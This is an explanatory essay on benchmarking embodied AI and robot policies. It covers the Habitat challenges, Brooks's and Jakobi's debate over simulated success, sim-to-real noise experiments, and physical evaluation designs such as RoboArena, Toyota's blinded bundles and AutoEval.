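The yearly Habitat challenges combined all the parts of the common task framework. Teams trained their agents however they liked and uploaded them in containers, packages that hold a program with everything it needs to run. The organizers' server then ran each agent in buildings that were new to the agent. By 2021 the organizers had split the testing into phases, as AI Habitat (2021) describes. A small practice set, with up to 100 submissions a day, let teams check that the server got the same result as their own computer. A second set, limited to 10 submissions a day, was used for the public leaderboard and for results reported in papers. A third was for the challenge itself. The limits matter because teams learn a little about the hidden scenes from every score, and a team with unlimited attempts could tune its agent to them.

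| Year | Task | Leading entry's SPL | Its success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | PointGoal, colour and depth | 0.948 | – |
| 2019 | PointGoal, colour only | 0.805 | – |
| 2020 | PointGoal, redesigned | 0.21 | 28% |
| 2021 | PointGoal, redesigned | 0.74 | 96% |
| 2021 | Find an object | 0.146 | 34% |
| 2022 | Find an object, new scenes | 0.32 | 54% |

Most of these figures come from *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022). The 2019 winner combined classical and learned components, so the contest did not simply confirm the advantage for learned methods that Savva and colleagues had just reported. In the colour-only track, *Habitat Challenge 2019* (AI Habitat, 2019) lists the teams Arnold (0.805) and Mid-level-Features (0.800) as joint first, while the two weakest entries scored 0.260.

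SPL fell to 0.21 in 2020 because the organizers had rewritten the task so that results would better predict performance on a real robot. They removed the perfect position sensor, added noise to movements and cameras, and stopped agents from sliding along walls. One year later the best entry reached 0.74 SPL and 96% success. Deitke and colleagues put the ceiling for an agent with perfect position information at 0.76 and 99% under these rules, so the organizers declared the task solved and dropped it.

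Attention then moved to finding an object, such as a chair or a bed, in an unfamiliar house. The apparent doubling of SPL from 2021 to 2022 is much harder to interpret than the PointGoal gain because the organizers changed the houses and cut the kinds of target object from 21 to 6. The 2022 ranking also depended on the metric. ProcTHOR, which was pre-trained in 10,000 computer-generated houses, had the best SPL, while a method that learned from human demonstrations had the best success rate, 60%, with an SPL of 0.30.

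*Habitat Matterport 3D Semantics Dataset* (2023) reports that submissions to the object task rose from 400 in 2021 to 1,022 in 2022, and attributes the increase to the new set of houses. The 2023 edition added a task in which the agent looks for the particular object shown in a photograph. That edition is the latest navigation challenge on AI Habitat's home page, which still listed it as live in August 2026.

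### Common simulated tasks in 2026

No single simulated task seems to have taken PointGoal's place. Robot-arm researchers have LIBERO, on which the best models score close to the maximum, and newer suites such as MESA and RoboLab. For large models that take images and text, Stanford AIMS Lab's *EmbodiedBench* records results from 969 tasks in four simulated environments. It covers 11 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, and anyone can read sample tasks alongside the models' answers. These samples are useful for study, but *EmbodiedBench* is a benchmark in the sense above, without a sealed test.

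Robots' Last Exam, which opened to the public on 28 November 2026, is an ambitious recent attempt to set common tasks for embodied AI. According to Sina Tech's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), the developers rebuilt real workplaces in simulation from photographs and videos of people at work. An agent has to make a latte or ring up a customer's shopping from start to finish, without step-by-step instructions. The simulated equipment has to work too, so a barcode scanner registers an item only if the barcode is in its view. Before a job enters the exam, a reference agent that can read the simulator's internal state must complete it, which proves that a solution exists.

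The first round tested nine general-purpose models on 16 complete jobs, and each model attempted every job with two different bodies. When the models controlled a pair of free-floating grippers and movable cameras, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5 of the 16 jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 2 and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 1. When they controlled a simulated two-armed mobile robot with real joint limits, no model completed any. Nothing else about the jobs changed, so the results show how much performance depends on the choice of body and action space.

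Opus 5.5 finished only two jobs, but it passed nearly half of 80 separate steps taken from such jobs. Each separate step starts from a correct state, while errors in a full job carry over from one step to the next. Each model tried each job only once, so Fable's 5 out of 16 is compatible with a true success rate of about 11% to 59%, and its lead over Opus is weak evidence that it is better at these jobs.

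The team also compared its simulator with reality on three tasks: pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag. GPT-6 Astra wrote the control programs, the team debugged them in simulation, and the programs then ran unchanged on a physical two-armed robot. They succeeded in 85.6% of the physical trials, and on each task the success rate was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation. That is a good result for liquids and soft bags, but it is weaker evidence for the exam's rankings, because the check used only one model and a different robot from the exam's.

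The exam has the referee that Donoho's definition requires, since the organizers check the finished work independently. It has no common training set, and the developers have made the first ten scenes public and invited others to contribute more. It therefore measures what existing models can do in an unfamiliar job, which is a reasonable goal, but it lacks the sealed test that disciplined the DARPA programmes.

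### Does a shared task narrow the field?

Kenneth Church helped bring data-driven methods back into language research in the 1990s and later regretted how completely they had taken over. He wrote that he and his colleagues had wanted their methods included, but now there was "no longer much room for anything else". Church and Hestness worry that publication has come to depend on better numbers, with little regard for insight. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, add that the chase for top scores crowds out collaboration between disciplines. Jack Godfrey, who built a well-known speech dataset, saw a large gap between systems' performance in academic contests and their performance on the tasks sponsors cared about.

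Church and Hestness still think the field is better off than when the opinion of the highest-paid person decided arguments. Corke and colleagues accept the danger but say organizers should keep changing the task, and can use each change to steer researchers towards neglected problems. Habitat's 2020 redesign, for example, moved researchers from agents that always knew their location to agents that had to work it out, and these agents improved quickly.

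The Habitat results also suggest that a shared task limits the questions researchers study more than the methods they use. A hybrid system won in 2019. In a related 2021 contest, agents had to visit several objects in order. A learned system with extra training signals won, succeeding in 55% of trials, while two systems built on maps and route planning succeeded in 52% and 36%, and the learned baseline in 12%.

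Another remedy is to run many different tasks at once, which the embodied AI workshops tried. Facebook AI (2021) launched that year's Habitat Challenge together with eight other contests and presented this as a move towards a common framework. But the number of capable teams is limited. The contest on navigating around movable clutter and walking people drew 4 entries in 2020 and 6 in 2021, and one on finding the source of a sound drew 8 teams over two years. With so few entrants, competition is weak, and a low best score may only mean that few teams tried.

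Corke and colleagues concede that standardized challenges will not suit every kind of research, particularly the design of new hardware. Simulated tasks exclude hardware design entirely, because their rules must fix the robot's body, cameras and actions to make scores comparable. A laboratory with an idea for a better gripper, for example, could not submit it.

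## Why roboticists distrusted simulated success

A shared simulated task can be fair to every entrant and still test the wrong thing. Roboticists made this criticism decades before Habitat, and Rodney Brooks made it most forcefully. Brooks led the mobile robot group at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory around 1990. His objection to simulators was part of a larger complaint that AI researchers worked on descriptions of the world that they had written themselves.

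### The world as its own best model

Much AI research at the time concerned programs that reasoned with symbols. In one classic puzzle, a monkey must get some bananas, and the program receives the scene as a list of boxes, bananas and what is above what. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, pointed out that the right description depends on the task. A program that had to decide whether the bananas were rotten would need a quite different list. Researchers assumed that computer vision would eventually produce such descriptions, and until then they wrote them by hand.

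Brooks wanted programs to be connected to the world through sensors and motors from the beginning, arguing that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail there is to know. A robot's designer also has to make everything explicit, because every shortcut affects how well the machine works.

Herbert, a robot from Rodney Brooks's laboratory, wandered through offices collecting empty soda cans from desks. A laser-based can finder drove the robot until its arm was in line with a can, but it sent no message to the arm. The arm's own program monitored the wheels and started moving when they stopped. The hand closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers, and the arm then pulled back. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can and the robot would take it. A simulated Herbert would show this ability only if someone had thought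 to include a person holding out a can.

Brooks's *Artificial Life and Real Robots* (1991) deals with evolving robot programs. A computer starts with random programs, keeps and recombines the ones that score best, and repeats this for many generations. Simulation was tempting because this takes far more trials than a physical robot can easily provide. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey quote Brooks's warning in their 1995 reply, *Noise and The Reality Gap*. He thought it "a near certainty" that programs that worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones, because real sensing and movement are different and very hard to simulate. He wrote that sensors deliver at best "a fuzzy approximation" of what they seem to measure, and often something else altogether. The second half of his paper nevertheless proposes techniques for evolving programs for physical robots.

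### "Doomed to succeed"

Roboticists have a saying that "simulation is doomed to succeed." Balakirsky, Carpin and colleagues (2009) report in *From Simulation to Real Robots with Predictable Results* that many robot developers share this sentiment, and they credit the words to "[Brooks] p. 209". This second-hand attribution does not establish that Brooks coined the phrase, so it is better treated as a common saying.

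Roboticists joked that a researcher who builds both the robot's program and its simulated world can keep adjusting them until the program works, which shows only that the two fit each other. Balakirsky and colleagues write that simulators do a fair-to-good job on the events their builders expect but fail on unexpected ones. They attribute most of these failures to deficient models, and their chapter sets out a method for building better models of movement and sensors.

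Taken literally, the saying is false of public benchmarks. Entrants did badly in Habitat's 2020 challenge and in Robots' Last Exam because they had not built the simulators and could not adjust them. The saying does fit a researcher who can adjust the simulator and, more loosely, a field that has tuned its methods against the same simulator for years.

### The objection in four steps

The sceptics' argument can be set out like this:

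1. A simulator contains only what its builder thought mattered.
2. What builders leave out tends to be what makes physical action hard, such as noisy sensing, friction and contact.
3. Designers and learning algorithms adapt to the simulator, including its errors.
4. So success in simulation is weak evidence of success on a robot, and difficulties that exist only in simulation draw research away from the real ones.

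### What builders leave out

Even Jakobi's (1997) *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, the most ambitious defence of simulation from the period, starts from the premise that a simulator models only a finite set of features, and models those inaccurately.

A simulation's omissions do not always matter, though. Jakobi and colleagues simulated Khepera, a cylindrical robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects. They modelled the distance from each sensor to the nearest object but left out the object's height, because it made no important difference to this robot. Physical experiments are simplified too, as Bryson and colleagues argued. The real Khepera avoided four cardboard cylinders in a wooden arena 50 cm square, a much simpler setting than an office.

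The cardboard in the arena reflects infrared light unevenly whether or not the experimenter has thought about it, while a simulator includes this effect only if someone adds it. A physical test can therefore surprise its designer in ways that a simulated one cannot, although the surprises are limited to what is in that particular room.

Brooks argued from the history of life that the sensing and movement that simulations leave out are the hard part. Single cells appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish and vertebrates about 550 million years ago and humans 2.5 million years ago, while expert knowledge goes back only a few hundred years. Most of evolutionary time thus went into sensing and moving, and he concluded that reasoning is rather simple once those are in place. He rejected the opposite reading, that symbols were the key invention and everything sped up once they existed,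 because symbol-based mobile robots performed worse than his own. The time evolution took is a rough guide at best to what engineers will find difficult, but it was broadly right about which skills would remain unsolved.

Poor simulators in the early 1990s also explain some of the distrust. Jakobi and colleagues cite the roboticist Tim Smithers's complaint that the word "simulation" had lost much of its meaning. Many programs called simulations were abstract models of imaginary robot-like things, built without measurements from a real robot. Objections to those programs do not automatically apply to a simulator fitted to a particular robot.

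Even carefully built simulations can contain errors. In *SO-101 Bench*, the 2026 comparison of five policies on matching simulated and physical layouts, the model GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in 9 of 9 simulated trials and 3 of 9 physical ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place. This gives limited support to the claim that simulators go wrong at contact, because the error came from a wrong weight, which is easy to measure, rather than from physics that nobody knows how to simulate. Tight insertions and soft materials are harder to simulate because the equations themselves are in doubt.

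### Controllers that exploited the simulator

The claim that learning algorithms adapt to a simulator's errors has the best experimental support, and much of it comes from people who were defending simulation. Jakobi and colleagues evolved small neural networks to control the simulated Khepera. In one task the robot had to cover ground without hitting anything. The score for a trial was

F = V × (1 − √D)

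where V is the summed speed of the wheels and D measures how far the robot's turns to one side outweighed its turns to the other, with both scaled to a standard range. A fast robot that turned left and right about equally scored well. In the other task the robot had to drive to a desk lamp. Each evolutionary run started from 64 random networks and made 1,000 evaluations, which took 40 minutes to an hour on a workstation of the time.

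Jakobi and colleagues measured how much the real robot's sensors and motors fluctuated, then evolved networks in simulation with no noise, noise of the measured size, and twice that much. They ran evolution five times for each combination of task and noise level and loaded the 30 resulting networks onto the real robot.

One network from the noise-free simulator drove around the arena forever, turning exactly 90 degrees each time. Without noise, the same situation always produced the same turn, so this strategy scored well. The real robot never turned by exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off its circuit and ran into things because the network did not use the sensors on one side.

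Too much simulated noise caused a stranger failure, in which a network came to rely on the noise. A lamp-seeking network from the double-noise simulator used one light sensor on each side, and each sensor drove the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp exactly, the light only just reached both sensors. The network read its inputs in coarse bands, and the two readings together were too low to move the robot forward. In the simulator, the exaggerated noise occasionally pushed both readings up a band at once, and the robot advanced. The real robot's smaller fluctuations rarely did this, so it jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

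The team gave this network 7 out of 10 for its behaviour in simulation, the second-best mark of the five in its group, but it was useless on the robot.

Systems trained on real data can have the same problem. Jakobi repeats a well-known story, possibly a legend, about a military neural network trained to detect tanks in photographs. All the tank pictures were taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, so the network had learned to recognize the time of day. A policy trained in one physical laboratory can likewise come to rely on that laboratory's accidental features. But a simulator errs in the same direction on every one of a million trials, which gives a learning algorithm many chances to find the flaw.

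### How much noise to add

Jakobi and colleagues marked each network out of 10 for how well it behaved in simulation and for how closely its behaviour on the real robot matched. The averages were:

| Task | Noise in the simulator | Behaviour in simulation | Match with the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | none | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Avoiding obstacles | as measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles | double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
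| Finding the lamp | none | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Finding the lamp | as measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Finding the lamp | double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Noise of the measured size gave the best match in both tasks. The gaps of one or two points are only suggestive, because each row covers just five networks and the researchers gave the marks themselves. In the double-noise lamp group alone, match scores ranged from 2 to 7.

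Contrary to Brooks's "near certainty", the team never saw a network over the whole project whose real behaviour bore no resemblance to its simulated behaviour, though how closely the two matched varied. They suspected that Brooks had been thinking of other robots, since Khepera has very accurate motors and is probably much easier to simulate than most. They also doubted that their approach would extend far. Even on Khepera, the interference between the sensors' infrared and ambient-light modes was difficult to simulate, and they still recommended evolving controllers on real hardware for complicated sensing.

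Jakobi and colleagues review mixed results from other groups of the time. Controllers evolved in a very crude model of a Lego robot behaved quite differently on the robot itself. Controllers for a Nomad 200 robot, which used sonar to recognize landmarks, behaved much as they had in the manufacturer's simulator, though a little less successfully. Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi built their simulator from sample readings taken with a real Khepera's sensors. Their controllers transferred badly at first but became robust after a few more generations of evolution on the physical robot. Miglino, Lund and Nolfi (1995) also sampled the world through the robot's own sensors and motors. They compared scores in simulation with scores on the robot, which is closer to a test of predictivity than judging resemblance by eye.

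Simple noise models disturb every sensor independently. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* later added disturbances that several sensors share, and controllers evolved with both kinds of noise transferred better to real robots. A plausible reason is that a passing shadow affects neighbouring sensors together, so a controller cannot average out the error across them as it can when the errors are independent.

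### The radical envelope of noise

To match the measured noise, someone has to measure the robot carefully. Two sceptics, Maja Mataric and Dave Cliff, argued in 1996 that as robots and tasks became more complicated, validated simulators would become too slow and too hard to build to save any time. Jakobi replied that a simulator can be crude, as long as the learning algorithm cannot exploit the crude parts.

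He divides a simulator into a "base set" and "implementation aspects". The base set consists of the interactions between robot and world that the builder models as the basis for the behaviour. The implementation aspects are everything else, which the program needs in order to run but which has no basis in reality. A controller will transfer to a real robot if it relies only on the base set and can cope with inaccuracies in how the simulator models it. To evolve such controllers, the builder varies the implementation aspects so widely from trial to trial that a controller relying on them cannot succeed consistently. The builder also varies the base set, but only by about as much as the uncertainty in modelling it.

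The variation has to occur between trials, because a controller can come to depend on noise that is present in every trial, as did the network that could reach the lamp only with double noise.

Jakobi's test case was a T-shaped maze. A Khepera robot drives down a corridor, passes a lamp on its left or right, and must turn towards that side at the junction, so its network has to store which side the lamp was on. Khepera's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm, and at that range a T-maze looks like a plain corridor almost everywhere. Jakobi therefore simulated an endless straight corridor instead of a T-maze. After a certain distance, the program moved the robot to the middle of a second corridor and turned it 90 degrees, so that it faced a wall with open space on either side, as at a real junction.

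The simulation had one error, a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has the opening the robot has just come through. Whenever the sensors reached that stretch of wall, the simulator returned very high values in some trials, low ones in others and random ones in the rest. A network that relied on those readings would turn the correct way in some trials and the wrong way in others. Each network's score was its average over ten trials, so networks that relied on the readings scored lower than networks that did not. The program also varied the corridors' width between 13 and 23 cm, the length of the lit section, the robot's starting angle, the response of its sensors and how straight it drove.

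The whole simulator was about 300 lines of code, and a run took around four hours. The same number of trials on a physical robot would have taken more than 17 months. Jakobi loaded one evolved network onto a real Khepera and ran it 60 consecutive times, 20 times in each of three mazes with corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. The robot turned the correct way every time, even in the 11 cm corridors, which were narrower than any in the simulation. Sixty successes in sixty trials imply a true success rate above about 94% for that network in those mazes. In a second experiment, a camera-carrying robot suspended from a gantry learned in a similarly crude simulator to tell a triangle from a square and steer towards the triangle, and it did so robustly in the real world.

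These results weaken the objection, as Brooks had put it, to training in simulation, but the case for testing in simulation needs other support. Jakobi counts a transfer as successful if the robot reliably does the task, and he explicitly makes no comparison between behaviour in simulation and behaviour in reality. He never meant his simulator to forecast a success rate, and only consistent success in it carries over to the real robot. A network that scored 70% in simulation might have failed mostly on readings from the fictitious back wall, and would then have done far better in the real maze.

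The method also depends on the builder's judgment. The builder has to choose the base set and identify the implementation aspects, which Jakobi admits can be subtle and hard to find. If the builder misses one, every trial contains the same flaw and evolution can exploit it. If the variation is too wide, no reliable controller evolves.

*Closed-Loop Neuromorphic Benchmarks* later argued that minimal simulations of Jakobi's kind could be used for testing as well as training. The paper concerns neuromorphic hardware, computer chips built to work like networks of neurons, for which physical trials had the familiar drawbacks. A minimal simulation suits a question like "does this chip control things robustly?", because a controller that copes with many different invented worlds probably does not depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. It is much less suitable for finding out how often one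 robot will drop a can in one kitchen.

Roboticists now use a closely related method called domain randomization, in which the simulator varies properties such as mass, friction and lighting between training trials. OpenAI's Dactyl project used it to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, without training the policy on real data.

### Working on the wrong problems

Brooks thought artificial tasks did harm by shaping what researchers worked on, as well as by giving misleading scores. In what he called "puzzlitis", researchers try to show that a system is general by picking the most obscure case in their field and demonstrating that the system can handle it. Brooks objected that a physical robot would hardly ever meet such cases, and that the extra machinery for solving them made the system more complicated and less robust. He wanted puzzles that arise naturally when a machine moves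 around in the world. In *Intelligence without Reason*, which Jakobi and colleagues cite on this point, he warned that models of this kind could lead people to study problems that do not exist in reality and ignore ones that do.

Habitat's history partly supports him. The 2019 task gave agents a perfect position sensor, and so rewarded a form of navigation no robot can perform. But the 2020 redesign shows that a simulated task can also steer people towards a real difficulty once its organizers know what it is. Organizers usually learn this from tests on physical robots, which is how they discovered that agents were sliding along simulated walls.

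*Intelligence without Robots*, an early reply to Brooks, accepted his demand for complete agents in real environments but denied that this requires robots. It pointed out that operating systems and databases are also real environments in which agents can act, and that experiments there take less money, effort and expertise than experiments with robots. It called robotics neither necessary nor sufficient for AI research, a phrase Bryson and colleagues reused in 2000. The software agents of 2026 tend to support this claim, but a database has no friction, so experiments in one cannot show whether a gripper will hold an object.

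Brooks conceded that his own group, like traditional AI, was hoping its ideas would generalize. Traditional AI did sophisticated reasoning in impoverished settings and hoped the ideas would carry over to messy ones, while his group did simple tasks in messy settings and hoped to extend the ideas to more sophisticated tasks. He called the two approaches somewhat complementary. "Elephants Don't Play Chess" also argues that an elephant can have intelligence worth studying even though it does not play chess. By the same reasoning, a navigation test without realistic friction can still be a fair test of finding one's way.

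Some sceptics accept simulation but want researchers to use it more carefully. In a 2014 post titled *Robot simulators and why I will probably reject your paper*, the Bristol roboticist Alan Winfield argued that a simulation is a scientific instrument like any other, so researchers have to choose it to fit the purpose, calibrate it for the task and interpret its results in light of its limits. He wanted dull graphs showing how researchers had tested and validated their algorithm rather than animations of simulated robots. On this view a simulated success can be good evidence, but researchers have to show that it is.

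### Sceptics in 2025 and 2026

Brooks still opposes the consensus, but his target is now humanoid robots. Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*, a profile from late 2025, reports that he does not expect general-purpose humanoids in homes any time soon and considers them unsafe around people. In a September 2025 essay, he predicted that investors would lose a great deal of money on today's humanoids over the next 15 years. These objections concern physical machines and people's hopes for them, so they would stand even if simulators were perfect.

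Researchers now quantify the case against simulated success by running simulated and physical trials side by side. In *SO-101 Bench*, every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. On matching layouts, a policy's simulated and physical trials had the same outcome 56% to 91% of the time, depending on the policy. Policies succeeded only in simulation in 57 pairs of trials and only on the robot in 10. The benchmark's developers advise reading a simulated success rate as an upper bound, while trusting comparisons between policies. Treating the rate as an upper bound is sound for their setup but not in general, since the simulators understated success in *SimFoundry*'s dish stacking and the Toyota team's mug task.

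This complaint is much milder than Brooks's, since the programs do not "completely fail" on the robot and the ranking stays the same. The only part left from 1991 is the claim that simulated success rates are too high because the simulator omits or misrepresents something that makes the physical task harder.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that write and run programs for physical machines, repeats another part of the objection. It notes that simulation lets an agent test a program easily, but that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also works on the robot. Figures do exist for one of the systems it covers, ReSkill, which rebuilds a real task in simulation from one human operator's demonstration, develops a program there and runs it unchanged on the robot. Over eight tasks with ten trials each, the programs succeeded in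 72 of 80 simulated trials (90%) and 62 of 80 physical ones (about 78%). The drop is probably real, but with 80 trials on each side it could be anything from a couple of percentage points to more than 20.

The same survey describes a more modest use of simulators, to which the old objection barely applies. One group corrects AI-written drone code in simulation so that a faulty version never reaches a real aircraft. RoboScript lets developers check code in the Gazebo simulator before a physical arm runs it, and SHRIMP shows users a preview of the robot's plan. Nobody in these cases treats a simulated pass as proof. The simulator only has to catch gross errors, such as a drone flying into the ground, and it can do that with a poor model of friction. However, a simulator with the wrong flaws will also reject some programs that would have worked.

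## Common tasks on physical robots

Researchers who distrust simulators can still share a common task if they run it on real machines. Fairness then becomes the main difficulty, because laboratories can't copy one another's tables, lighting and robot arms as easily as they can copy a simulator. Organizers have therefore standardized some parts of the test and let the rest vary.

### Shared objects, sites and robots

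Objects are the easiest part of a physical test to standardize. In 2015 researchers from Yale, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley published the YCB set, a collection of household items and tools with matching digital models. Two laboratories can now test grasping on the same mustard bottle. But their arms, cameras and success criteria may still differ, so comparing their success rates is risky.

A contest at a single site also gives every team the same scene and referee. At the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in 2015, robots had to open a door and turn a valve on a set course. In the Amazon Picking Challenge, which began the same year, they took products from warehouse shelves. Many teams brought their own machines, so the results compared whole robots rather than policies alone. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) add in *RoboArena* that central challenges usually cover few tasks and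 are sometimes held on only one date.

Remote access also lets every team test on the same robot setup. TOTO ("Train Offline, Test Online", 2023) let researchers train on recorded demonstrations and submit policies to run on shared hardware. Because its training data is public and a host runs the test, it comes close to the common task framework. According to Zhou and colleagues, such hosted systems generally still need a person to supervise trials or reset the scene. The Real Robot Challenge avoided this by using hand-written scoring rules and a task that needed no resets, but few household tasks can be tested this way.

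RB2 (2021) ran the test in several laboratories and merged their rankings instead of their raw scores, because scores can differ widely between laboratories while the order stays the same. For example, policy 1 might beat policy 2 by 80% to 60% in one laboratory and by 45% to 30% in another with worse lighting. RB2 compared learning methods, and Atreya and colleagues point out that researchers had to retrain each policy for every new laboratory and task. This kept the number of tasks small.

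The HomeRobot challenge of 2023 used a simulator for the early rounds and a physical robot for the final. The robot had to find an object in a home, pick it up and put it somewhere else. Teams uploaded their code, and the organizers ran it in simulated homes built with Habitat. The final took place in an apartment that Meta had built for the purpose. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, written by one of the organizers, reports that roughly 60 teams submitted entries and that the organizers briefly tested three of them on the real robot. The same entry won in both settings. It relied on explicit models and planning, and used learning mainly to recognize objects.

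That agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because the simulated winner would have come first among three teams one time in three by chance. A qualifying round in simulation also can't reveal which failed entries would have done well on the robot, since they are never tested on it. The organizer calls the experiment a middling success. Much of the work went into tracking down simulator bugs, and the $25,000 robot was probably too expensive for most teams to buy and practise on.

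### Blind votes in RoboArena

RoboArena standardizes much less than these earlier designs. It uses the DROID platform, a Franka arm on a movable table with a standard set of cameras, which several universities already had. When an evaluator requests two policies, a central server picks them at random and hides their names. The evaluator arranges any scene, writes any instruction, and runs one policy after the other from starting states that match as closely as possible. They give each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, say which one they preferred and explain why. Only the two trials within a pair have to match, so the next comparison can take place in another country with different objects.

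To turn these votes into a ranking, researchers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each policy an ability θ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A computer then searches for the abilities that make the recorded votes most probable. If A beats B in three votes out of four, the gap between them is about 1.1. If B beats C just as often, the gap between A and C is 2.2, and the model predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly.

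The model assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions, and in RoboArena each evaluator chooses the task. Atreya and colleagues therefore add a difficulty τ for each of several hidden types of task, the share ν of comparisons that belong to each type, and an adjustment ψ for policies that are unusually good or bad at it:

P(A beats B) = Σₜ νₜ × σ(θ_A + ψ_A,ₜ − τₜ) × [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B,ₜ − τₜ)]

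For each type of task, the model multiplies the chance that A succeeds by the chance that B fails. If A has an ability of 1, B has an ability of 0 and there are no adjustments, then on a task of difficulty 0, A alone succeeds 37% of the time and B alone 13%. On a task of difficulty 5, the figures are 1.8% and 0.7%, so almost every comparison ends with two failures and gives little evidence of which policy is better. The model estimates the abilities, difficulties and adjustments from the votes, without any description of the tasks.

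For the 2025 study, evaluators at seven universities made 612 comparisons, each between two of seven policies. To check the method, they also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 trials, and ranked all seven by average progress. The ranking from votes matched this full ranking better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy did. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check somewhat favours RoboArena, because the full ranking uses RoboArena's tasks and includes the 1,224 trials that people voted on. The result still supports the idea that a general-purpose policy needs testing in many scenes.

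A vote also measures something slightly different from success. Evaluators regularly gave both policies the same progress score but preferred one, for example because it moved more quickly or confidently.

RoboArena has since become a public leaderboard, and simulator developers use it as a reference. NVIDIA, for example, reports that rankings on its RoboLab benchmark correlate strongly with RoboArena's. In June 2026, The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* reported that Spirit v1.6 led with 1,924 points, ahead of NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy with 1,881. On the usual Elo scale, a 43-point gap means the leader wins about 56% of comparisons. Distinguishing that rate from 50% using only direct comparisons between the two would take roughly 500 of them.

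Once a ranking matters commercially, people have a reason to manipulate it. Also in June, Pertsch (2026) wrote in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that the maintainers had seen some evidence of manipulation and had taken steps to protect the benchmark. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* adds that some teams volunteered as evaluators but often left assigned comparisons unfinished. Blinding may not prevent this, because teams host their own policies. A team could probably see from its server when its policy was running and abandon comparisons it was about to lose. The leaderboard now marks entries with few comparisons.

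### Toyota's bundles

The TRI LBM Team at Toyota took nearly the opposite approach and controlled as much as it could. It ran 1,800 physical trials to test whether training a policy on many tasks first makes it better at a particular one. The trials were grouped into bundles, so that a comparison of three policies used bundles of three trials from the same starting state, one per policy, in random order. The evaluator did not know which policy was running. Before each trial, a screen showed the desired scene laid over the live camera picture, and the evaluator moved the objects until the two matched.

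If the lamps dim or a gripper loosens during the day, a bundle spreads the effect over all the policies. A group that tests its own policy on Monday and a rival policy on Friday does not have this protection. *Rho* (2026), which introduces a vision-language-action model, uses a similar design with 30 starting states per task. A trial counts as a failure if the operator stops it because the policy is about to break something, but the operator repeats the trial if a camera fails before the policy has really started.

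Even on physical robots, rankings of policies carry over to new conditions better than absolute success rates do. Google Research's *The Importance of A/B Testing in Robotics* concludes that the measured difference between two policies run side by side holds up when researchers repeat the experiment. Each policy's own success rate means less, because conditions drift and nobody knows how much they affected the result that day. The Toyota team makes a similar point about task difficulty. It aimed for tasks with success rates near 50%, where differences show up best, and it treats the relative rates as the important result.

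Human scorers also make mistakes. A second group rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 physical trials and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of those they rechecked. On more detailed questions, such as whether the robot had grasped an apple, they disagreed about 6% of the time.

Even 50 trials can reliably reveal only the largest differences between policies, according to the TRI LBM Team's project page. The team needed more trials than robotics papers usually run to measure many of its effects, and it sees a significant risk that many of those papers report statistical noise. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* describes an evaluator who ran two policies 20 times each, blind, on putting an energy bar on a tray, and could not say which was more successful.

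Scoring partial progress can help distinguish between policies. On five long tasks, such as coring and slicing an apple, the Toyota team compared a policy with broad prior training against one trained only on the task being tested. The share of steps completed distinguished the policies on four tasks, while success rates from the same trials distinguished them on two.

### Robots that reset and score themselves

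Zhou and colleagues' AutoEval system reduces the human work rather than the number of trials. A person moves the arm around for about ten minutes and saves roughly 1,000 images of successes and failures. An existing vision-language model, fine-tuned on these images, then judges success by answering a question such as "Is the drawer open?" For the resets, a person records about 100 demonstrations of putting the scene back, and a general robot policy learns from them. Setting up a new task takes one to three hours of human effort.

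Zhou and colleagues tested six policies on five tasks, 50 times each, both with AutoEval and with a person in charge. They measured agreement between the two sets of results with Pearson correlation and mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely the paired success rates follow a straight line. MMRV penalizes wrong orderings. For each policy, it finds every other policy that AutoEval ranks on the wrong side of it and takes the largest gap in success rate between them in the human-run tests. MMRV is the average of these gaps over all policies, so 0 is perfect.

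In the invented simulator A, every success rate is 30 points too low, but the correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0 because a constant error affects neither measure. Simulator B, also invented, swaps policies 1 and 2, whose real success rates differ by 20 points. Its MMRV is (0.20 + 0.20 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.13, and its correlation is about 0.78.

AutoEval reached an average correlation of 0.942 and an MMRV of 0.015. When it ranked policies in the wrong order, their performance was nearly equal. But in 50 closely examined trials of putting a plastic eggplant in a sink, it wrongly counted three as successes because the robot had failed to reset the scene, presumably leaving the eggplant in the sink from an earlier trial. Such errors can raise a success rate by up to six points without anyone noticing.

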